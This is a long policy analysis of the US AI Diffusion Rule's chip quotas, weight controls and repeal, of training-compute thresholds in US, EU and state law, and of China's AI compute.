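The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, treats countries in three ways:

- The United States and 18 allies could trade chips among themselves without a quota. The allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips on without permission.
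- For Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, including China, BIS would normally refuse a licence.
- For everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached its quota, then refuse them.

The exemption for allies depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips would be used. A company whose parent was in Poland could not use it to get chips for a data centre in Germany.

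The quota was 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota was equal to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the quota. A government that gave the United States assurances about export controls and security could get up to twice the quota. Because the quota was set in processing power, a country that bought only the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would have reached it after about 22,000 chips.

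Every country in the third group started with the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got as much as Malta. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no quotas for later years. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the bureau wanted to take account of changes in security, politics and the industry.

### The exemption for small orders

A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. That comes to

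26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

These chips did not count towards the national quota. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, and gave universities and hospitals as examples of buyers. But 1,700 chips is a lot for a smuggler. Grunewald and Aird had imagined shell companies buying about 100 a year. Thirty shell companies using the full exemption could have bought 51,000 H100s in a year, more than a country's quota for three years.

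BIS had anticipated some of this. It applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries of one owner had to share it. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit. Exporters had to send BIS a copy of the certification and give notice before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. BIS would therefore have had a list of small buyers to investigate, but a smuggler could still have bought through several companies by hiding who owned them.

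### Approved data-centre operators

Large cloud companies could avoid the national quotas by gaining one of two kinds of approval as "validated end users", which are data-centre operators that BIS has vetted.

Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in any country outside the arms-embargoed group. In return, they could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. For example, an American company that owned a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. If it had bought another million for Texas, its allowance for Malaysia would have doubled to 140,000.

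Companies from other countries, except those under arms embargoes, could apply for national status, with each approval covering one country. Each company with this status had its own allowance there, separate from the country's quota. The allowance was scheduled to grow every quarter until it reached 5,064,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) in 2027.

| Who the limit applied to | TPP | H100s |
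|---|---|---|
| One buyer's exempt orders in a calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| One country with a government agreement | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| One national operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

A single approved operator could therefore have acquired more than six times its country's basic quota. The quotas mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted, and gave them a reason to apply for approval.

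Approval came with demanding conditions. An operator had to:

- meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor;
- keep windows out of server rooms and have either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response;
- vet staff who could enter the data centre alone, and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military;
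- remove any dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment;
- report twice a year how many chips it had in each data centre, including lost, broken and resold ones.

Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and describe how they could verify that chips had not left the country. The rule suggested measuring signal delay to nearby secure servers, which the Chip Security Act would later also allow. For approved operators, the rule would have combined a chip registry, customer checks and a form of location verification, all of which researchers had proposed in 2023 and 2024.

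### The control on closed models

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The diffusion rule was the first American export control on the weights of AI models. It initially applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took 10^26 operations or more. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

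Companies from the United States and allied countries could store controlled weights anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries, provided the data centre was secure enough. For example, the weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used. If a connection was fast enough to copy all the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that meant any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. The US government would normally refuse applications to send weights to companies based anywhere else.

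Using a model over the internet remained legal. Muehlhauser had wanted some limits on that too, because a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. BIS saw little point in protecting weights when better ones were publicly available. A Chinese company could therefore remove American models from the control by publishing the weights of a stronger model. The exemption for open models also left the most complete form of proliferation uncontrolled, since nobody can take back weights once they are public.

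The control also affected cloud computing. If a cloud company helped a Chinese customer train a controlled model, BIS considered it likely that the customer would then export the weights illegally. The company had to ask about the customer's plans and, if necessary, apply for a licence. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concludes that the rule restricted cloud services to Chinese developers and that dropping it reopened the gap.

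Unlike the 2026 licence for remote access, this would have covered a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia. It would still have missed most of what Chinese developers were doing. DeepSeek's V3 would have been exempt both because it is an open model and because training it took about 4% of the 10^26-operation threshold.

### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia objected on the day BIS published the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, said that officials had drafted the more than 200 pages in secret and that the rule would weaken American leadership without improving security. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, had already predicted that it would be among the most destructive regulations ever imposed on the American technology industry.

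Microsoft's position was more mixed. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January 2025 that the company could comply, but in February he asked the new administration to keep the security standards and remove the quotas, arguing that countries unsure of getting American chips would turn to China. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that critics generally shared this fear, expecting competitors to fill the gap and eventually match American companies.

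Allied governments objected to being sorted into groups. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, although the EU is a single market. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was one of the rule's few prominent defenders in the industry. In April 2025 it asked the government to keep the rule, let trusted countries earn larger quotas and lower the limit for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit. Both sides had commercial interests, since Nvidia and the cloud companies wanted to sell more abroad and Anthropic competes with developers who would use the exported chips.

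Defenders of the rule could reasonably argue that China would not fill the gap, at least in the short term. In June 2025, a month after telling officials not to enforce the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them within China. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips in May 2025, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Those 3,000 chips would have been a small fraction of what Malaysia could buy from Nvidia under its quota.

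The argument was weaker for the longer term. Governments plan data centres many years ahead, and a quota could make them invest in alternatives before those alternatives were any good. I think the diplomatic objection was stronger still. Poland hosts American troops, yet the rule gave it the same quota as Malaysia, which American officials suspected of letting chips through to China. BIS could have put more allies in the first group without weakening the controls on likely smuggling routes.

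### Dropping the rule without a replacement

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. Companies would otherwise have had to comply from 15 May (Kirkland & Ellis, *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, 2025). BIS's reasons were partly diplomatic. In a passage quoted by Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, BIS objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

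BIS published three guidance documents the same day. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export rules, which would also discourage other countries from buying them. Another listed signs of diversion for exporters to look for. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes the third, which covered chips used to train AI models and reminded companies that existing rules could require a licence if they knew of certain dangerous uses. Such a rule relies heavily on sellers' judgement, whereas the diffusion rule would have made BIS examine large sales in advance.

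The administration preferred deals with individual governments. Within days of the announcement, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, most of them for American companies' data centres. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* calls it in some ways an alternative to the diffusion rule, but one "focused entirely on export promotion".

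In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, but the department did not issue them. It later sent the promised replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review, then withdrew it in March 2026.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations during this time. It had narrowed the October 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to chips in the lower performance tier, because its new worldwide licence requirement already covered the upper tier. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could read the text as leaving no enforced licence requirement for an H100 bound for Alibaba's data centre in Malaysia.

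On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, BIS issued guidance confirming that sales like this still needed a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear throughout that period which parts of the rule were still valid, especially those that had restated earlier guidance.

It is hard to tell how many exporters took advantage of this. A company as large as Alibaba would probably have expected trouble for relying on a drafting accident. The episode shows a problem with ending a rule by announcement. BIS had merged old requirements into the new ones, so it could not stop enforcing the new ones without putting the old ones in doubt.

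### Licences for five countries

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, removing the worldwide licence requirement, the exemption for small orders and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept an exemption for chip manufacturing and kept American control over foreign-made chips worldwide. BIS needs that control because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many go to other countries without entering the United States.

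The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Shipments to American companies or their subsidiaries in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

This is much narrower than the diffusion rule and easier on American cloud companies. Under the old rule, Microsoft would have needed approval for a large data centre in Malaysia and could have put only 7% of its computing power there. Now it needs no licence to receive the chips, although the separate remote-access rule applies if it rents enough of them to Chinese customers. The change left companies from allied countries worse off. A Japanese cloud company could have become a universal operator on almost the same terms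 as Microsoft, but it now needs a licence for each of the five countries.

The American exemption sensibly saves BIS's limited staff for riskier buyers, but it relies on knowing who really owns a company. A smuggler could try to qualify by setting up an American parent. A list of five countries also gives smugglers a reason to move to a sixth. India, one of the transit points C4ADS found in trade records, is not on the list. The diffusion rule would have covered India and any other country smugglers chose next.

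The new requirement may not last either. BIS released it as Trump was traveling to China to meet Xi Jinping. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that he had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings in the past. A year earlier, the United States had suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce.

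### What went to Southeast Asia in the meantime

AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department did not act for eighteen months, which allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Much of this was legal because neither the purchases nor the rentals needed a licence. There is no precise total because BIS lacked the licence applications it would have received under the diffusion rule.

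The rule would not have stopped all of these sales. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would together have had quotas for about 200,000 H100s, worth $6 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting small orders or approved operators. The rule would also have let data centres rent chips to Chinese companies for running models, and for training models below the threshold. Chinese companies could have competed for a limited supply of rented chips, but most of their uses would have remained legal.

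Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore, was importing chips fast enough to use up a whole country's three-year quota in about a year. To get more, it would have had to apply for national status, show BIS its owners and customers, and explain how it would verify where its chips were. Those disclosures might have exposed a diversion scheme early, if prosecutors' allegations are true.

But a licence application helps only if officials act on what they learn from it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department had not. Given that reluctance, the department might have granted Megaspeed its licences.

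Timing also limits what the rule could have prevented. The $510 million figure in the Supermicro indictment covers April and May 2025, and most of that period came before companies had to comply. BIS had given them four months to prepare and comment, which was reasonable for such a complicated rule, but it also allowed the next administration to cancel the rule before it had been tried.

BIS might have struggled to run the system in any case. Its small staff would have had to process licences from most of the world, track every quota and inspect approved operators. The exemption for small orders would have reduced the work, but lowering its limit to stop smugglers, as Anthropic suggested, would have increased it.

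The rule is better evidence about whether officials could turn the 2023 ideas into law. Muehlhauser had warned that none of his ideas was detailed enough to implement. By January 2025 BIS had written definitions, quotas, exemptions and reporting duties for a worldwide system, but it had not persuaded the companies and allies the system would affect.

### Verdict

The United States adopted worldwide chip licensing and an export control on closed model weights in January 2025. BIS never enforced either and repealed both in November 2026, leaving no American export control on model weights. Five countries now face a licence requirement that resembles part of the old system. Nobody has adopted the licence Muehlhauser proposed for large clusters inside the United States.

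It is unknown whether the quotas would have reduced smuggling. They would probably have slowed the growth of data centres serving Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, though they still allowed billions of dollars of sales. The warning that the rule would offend allies came true before the rule took effect. The prediction that buyers would turn to China was never tested, and Huawei had too few chips in 2025 and 2026 for buyers to switch on a large scale.

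## Thresholds on training compute

The diffusion rule's control on closed models began at 10^26 operations, the same number as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Researchers had suggested such thresholds for a different purpose, to decide which developers should have to follow safety rules. Legislators took up this idea more readily than any other compute proposal of 2023. By December 2026 it was in EU law and the laws of three American states. That month Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released during the year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

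### How to estimate training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4. Training compute is therefore about

6 × parameters × training tokens.

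Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American 10^26.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute about eighteenfold.

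Chip records provide a way to check the first estimate. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for the Llama model. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, which is fairly close to it. Outsiders can't do either calculation for most leading models because their developers no longer publish the numbers.

### What the threshold was for

Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a developer may not find them until after release. Safety duties therefore had to begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. A developer has to plan its training compute to book the chips, so it can know in advance whether it will cross a threshold, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

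One proposal was to start with models that used a very large amount of compute, perhaps more than any existing model. A footnote in the proposal cites an estimate that 10^26 operations would meet this description. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25.

A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares small developers from needing legal advice on whether the rules apply to them. Using that much compute on H100s costs about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour, which is more than a university or a typical start-up could spend.

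Schuett and colleagues expected compute to become an important factor in setting developers' duties because it is "a useful proxy" for performance. They suggested a voluntary pilot in which a few companies would report their compute use and capability test results to the government before and during training. Muehlhauser offered a compute budget as a simpler alternative to defining a level of general ability.

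All of these researchers knew that training compute was an imperfect proxy. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that better data and new algorithms can also produce leading models, so the definition of a frontier model should eventually account for more than compute. They also expected regulators to learn which training runs were likely to produce dangerous abilities, even when the resulting model was no longer among the best. Their proposal left out narrow models, such as one designed to find toxic molecules, which can be dangerous with very little compute. Schuett and colleagues warned that what counts as a frontier model changes over time.

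Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. Hooker's former co-authors had already conceded that compute was a rough proxy, so the disagreement was mostly about how far regulators could rely on it.

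### The federal reporting duty

Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

The order also made owners report large clusters, defined as those with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit, and the order did not specify which precision to use.

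The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on any such training run they planned for the next six months. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

The federal reporting duty thus ended before the threshold had been much use. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the revocation. Developers had to report plans as well as finished models, so officials may have learned of some large runs in 2024, but they never published what they received. The federal government has not replaced the duty. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)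 describes the federal approach as predominantly voluntary, though Newsom is a political opponent of Trump.

### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

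A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has many users, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Under the act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

### Compute and revenue in the state laws

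California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and uses 10^26 as well. It asks much less of developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind the law, had favoured training compute over other measures of cost but recommended combining it with further tests. SB 53 combines it with revenue:

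- any developer above the compute threshold must publish a brief transparency report on the model;
- a developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

According to a California Assembly analysis, the law doesn't prescribe specific safety measures, and legislators narrowed the bill by raising the revenue test from $100 million and removing a power to adjust the definition. The duties can begin before training ends, because a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

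SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test | Status in December 2026 |
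|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | 10^26 | None | Proposed in September 2024, never finished |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate other models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force from January 2027 |
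| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Revenue | In force from January 2027 |

### Anthropic's training runs

When SB 53 passed, the usual worry was that it would soon cover too many companies. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explained that more models could cross the threshold as computing improved and investment continued.

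However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available when they came out, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used "considerably less". He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

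Another Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, as backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's strongest line of models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If so, the threshold still covers the best models but misses others that are nearly as capable.

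Anthropic had the money for larger runs. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Even at the old price of $5 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost less than 4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the compute therefore went to other uses, such as experiments and running models for customers, which a threshold on a single model's training does not count.

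SB 53's effect on a developer with a model trained on less than 10^26 operations depends on the developer's other models. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, it needs a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many models below 10^26.

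### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason a leading model can need so little compute. Developers keep finding better ways to structure a model, choose its data and adjust its parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put results from many tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year.

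At that rate, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take, three years later,

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations.

On H100s the cost would drop from $350 million to about $1.6 million. Many universities could afford that.

The training compute needed to match a given model falls over time, but the rate is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that first took 10^26 operations to train.

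| Time since the first model | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

These calculations probably exaggerate how easy it is to shrink a model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a made-up example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but raises the efficiency of a 10^20 run by only 10%. If so, gains that companies measured on their largest models would not fully carry over to a run 216 times smaller. A model trained with less compute can also match an older one on tests without matching it at everything else.

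Even the slowest rate of efficiency gain in the table is a problem for a law written in 2023 and never updated. A fixed threshold may still work for years if the aim is only to monitor the leading developers. But to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves, and it will then reach the small developers that the 2023 proposals were meant to spare.

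As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more of them. This matters most for proposals that would use a threshold to ban training. Barnett describes a plan in which governments ban training runs above some size, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and let everyone keep using existing models. Such a ban fails if it misses one model, while a reporting law would only lose a report. Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict research into more efficient training if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. These restrictions would be much more intrusive than anything Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, and hard to verify in other countries.

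On LessWrong, backslashN saw Anthropic's figures as bad news for such agreements because a secret project might need fewer chips than the agreements' designers had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and guessed that matching Fable 5.0 would still take around 10^26 operations even with the latest methods. About 8,000 H100s could perform that many in a year.

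### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

The formula of 6 × parameters × tokens describes a model learning from existing text. Developers now spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Writing the attempts takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may discard most of them. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 50 trillion tokens of attempts, that alone comes to

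2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 10^25 operations,

as much as the EU's whole threshold. A law therefore has to state what counts. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to a model, as Orrick explains. This closes an obvious loophole but makes the total harder to predict, since a developer may keep improving a model for months after its release.

Distillation, which Muehlhauser had wanted to limit, is training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model's own training takes little compute, but its abilities depend partly on the compute used to train the larger one. Nesov speculates that Anthropic used distillation for at least one of its 2026 models. If the method is common, a count of the operations in each model's own training will increasingly understate what the model can do.

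Training thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a model. "Reasoning" models work through a problem before answering, and often do better the longer they work, so two customers can get different levels of ability from the same model depending on how much they spend. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run it. If dangerous results required enormous compute per question, only the owners of large clusters could produce them, and governments could watch those clusters, but a training threshold would not alert anyone to the danger.

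### Lowering the number

The simplest way to deal with drift is to update the threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency do this by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in the California Assembly. The bill would lower the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, and put outside evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and expects it to pass in similar form. The lower threshold would bring California into line with the EU. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, the cut would offset only about 15 months of gains, and the state would soon have to lower the threshold again.

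### Duties on developers

A revenue test is easy to check and does not become outdated as algorithms improve. It also makes a lower compute threshold more tolerable, because a small company can cross that threshold without taking on the heaviest duties. However, it can miss a well-funded developer with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. California would require a transparency report from such a company if it passed 10^26 operations, but would not require a safety framework until the company reached the revenue threshold.

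Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate large AI companies as a whole and could identify them by their annual spending on AI research and development. A spending test suits the way Anthropic spends its money. Regulating whole companies would also cover risks that arise before there is a finished model to regulate, such as poor security or the use of unreleased AI systems for research.

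According to Mowshowitz, another California bill, SB 27, would cap the share of a developer's compute that can go to AI research and development, and could limit how quickly capabilities advance. Regulators would have to decide which work counts as research, and a company could relabel some of its research to stay under the cap. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz liked other parts of the bill but worried about these caps.

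### Measuring ability directly

Another reply is to measure what a model can do, since compute is only a stand-in for that. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as more compute does, so a limit based on it would drift much less than a compute threshold.

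Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but pointed out that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, when it learns much of its skill at science and programming. A limit could therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could evade the limit by training a very capable model to be bad at predicting some trivial feature of text, such as the letter Z. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing.

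Tests of practical skills are closer to what regulators care about, but they have trouble keeping up with advances in AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 update from the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

California's criteria for revising SB 53 help explain why compute thresholds survive despite all this. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on advance notice and fairly well on simplicity, while capability tests fail on advance notice and are seldom simple. Compute does worse on verification. Kaplan's remark about public estimates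 shows that outsiders had been getting Anthropic's numbers wrong and that nobody could correct them until the company chose to. Revenue is easier to verify but indicates little about danger.

The most sensible design is probably a low compute threshold that triggers only a short report, with heavier duties for companies that have high revenue or research spending, or whose models do worryingly well on tests. This is close to what Anderljung and colleagues meant by a first filter. SB 53 has part of this structure, but its threshold is too high for a first filter if frontier models can stay below it.

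### Verdict

Governments adopted training-compute thresholds more widely than any other compute proposal of 2023. The US federal threshold lasted about a year before Trump revoked it, but the EU's and California's are in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. All of them require reports or safety measures rather than the licence to develop frontier models that Muehlhauser wanted.

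The EU has had the power to fine developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge. The thresholds have spared small developers, as intended, but they have been worse at identifying frontier models. The American threshold would have missed several of 2026's leading models.

Hooker was right that the link between compute and risk would keep changing, and similar warnings in the proposals themselves were also correct. Newsom's worry about small, specialised models remains plausible but is harder to assess from this record. The objection that licensing would protect big companies is untested, because these laws do not require a licence and put most of their burden on big companies.

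## Whether the controls held back Chinese AI models

The controls on chips and chipmaking equipment rested on the prediction that China would have less computing power and that its AI models would therefore be weaker or arrive later. By the end of 2025, China had roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. In mid-2026 its best models were still only about four to eight months behind the best American ones, and that lag had not clearly grown since 2023. Whether this counts as success depends partly on whether the controls were meant to reduce China's total compute, limit the largest training run one of its companies can carry out, or lengthen the lag between its models and American ones.

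### China's total compute

Epoch AI's study of smuggling contains enough information for a rough total. The chips in known diversion cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, came to roughly a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself by the end of 2025. That puts the legal and domestic stock at about 1.1 million. Adding the central estimate for smuggling gives

1.1 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

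The total would be 1.4 million at the low end of the smuggling range and 2.7 million at the high end. The legal part includes H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, for which Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion. The total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which nobody has counted well.

The United States has far more compute than China. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that put the US share of the world's compute at 74%. That is about 15 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or eight times China's total. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million in 2025, nearly as much as all of China had.

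The Substrate forecast that Chinese companies would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Nvidia's B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit operations, so this is roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents (345,000 to 1.4 million). China's stock would grow by about 40% in a year, but OpenAI's compute alone grew by about 800,000 H100-equivalents a year between 2023 and 2025.

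Comparing spending gives a similar result. At an assumed $50,000 each, 320,000 B300s would cost $16 billion. Even if buildings, power and networking doubled that, the total would be less than 5% of the $700 billion that Fortune expected big technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

### The largest training runs

A country's total compute is a poor guide to what one developer can train. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, several of which Epoch calls speculative. It also shows each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale.

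| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
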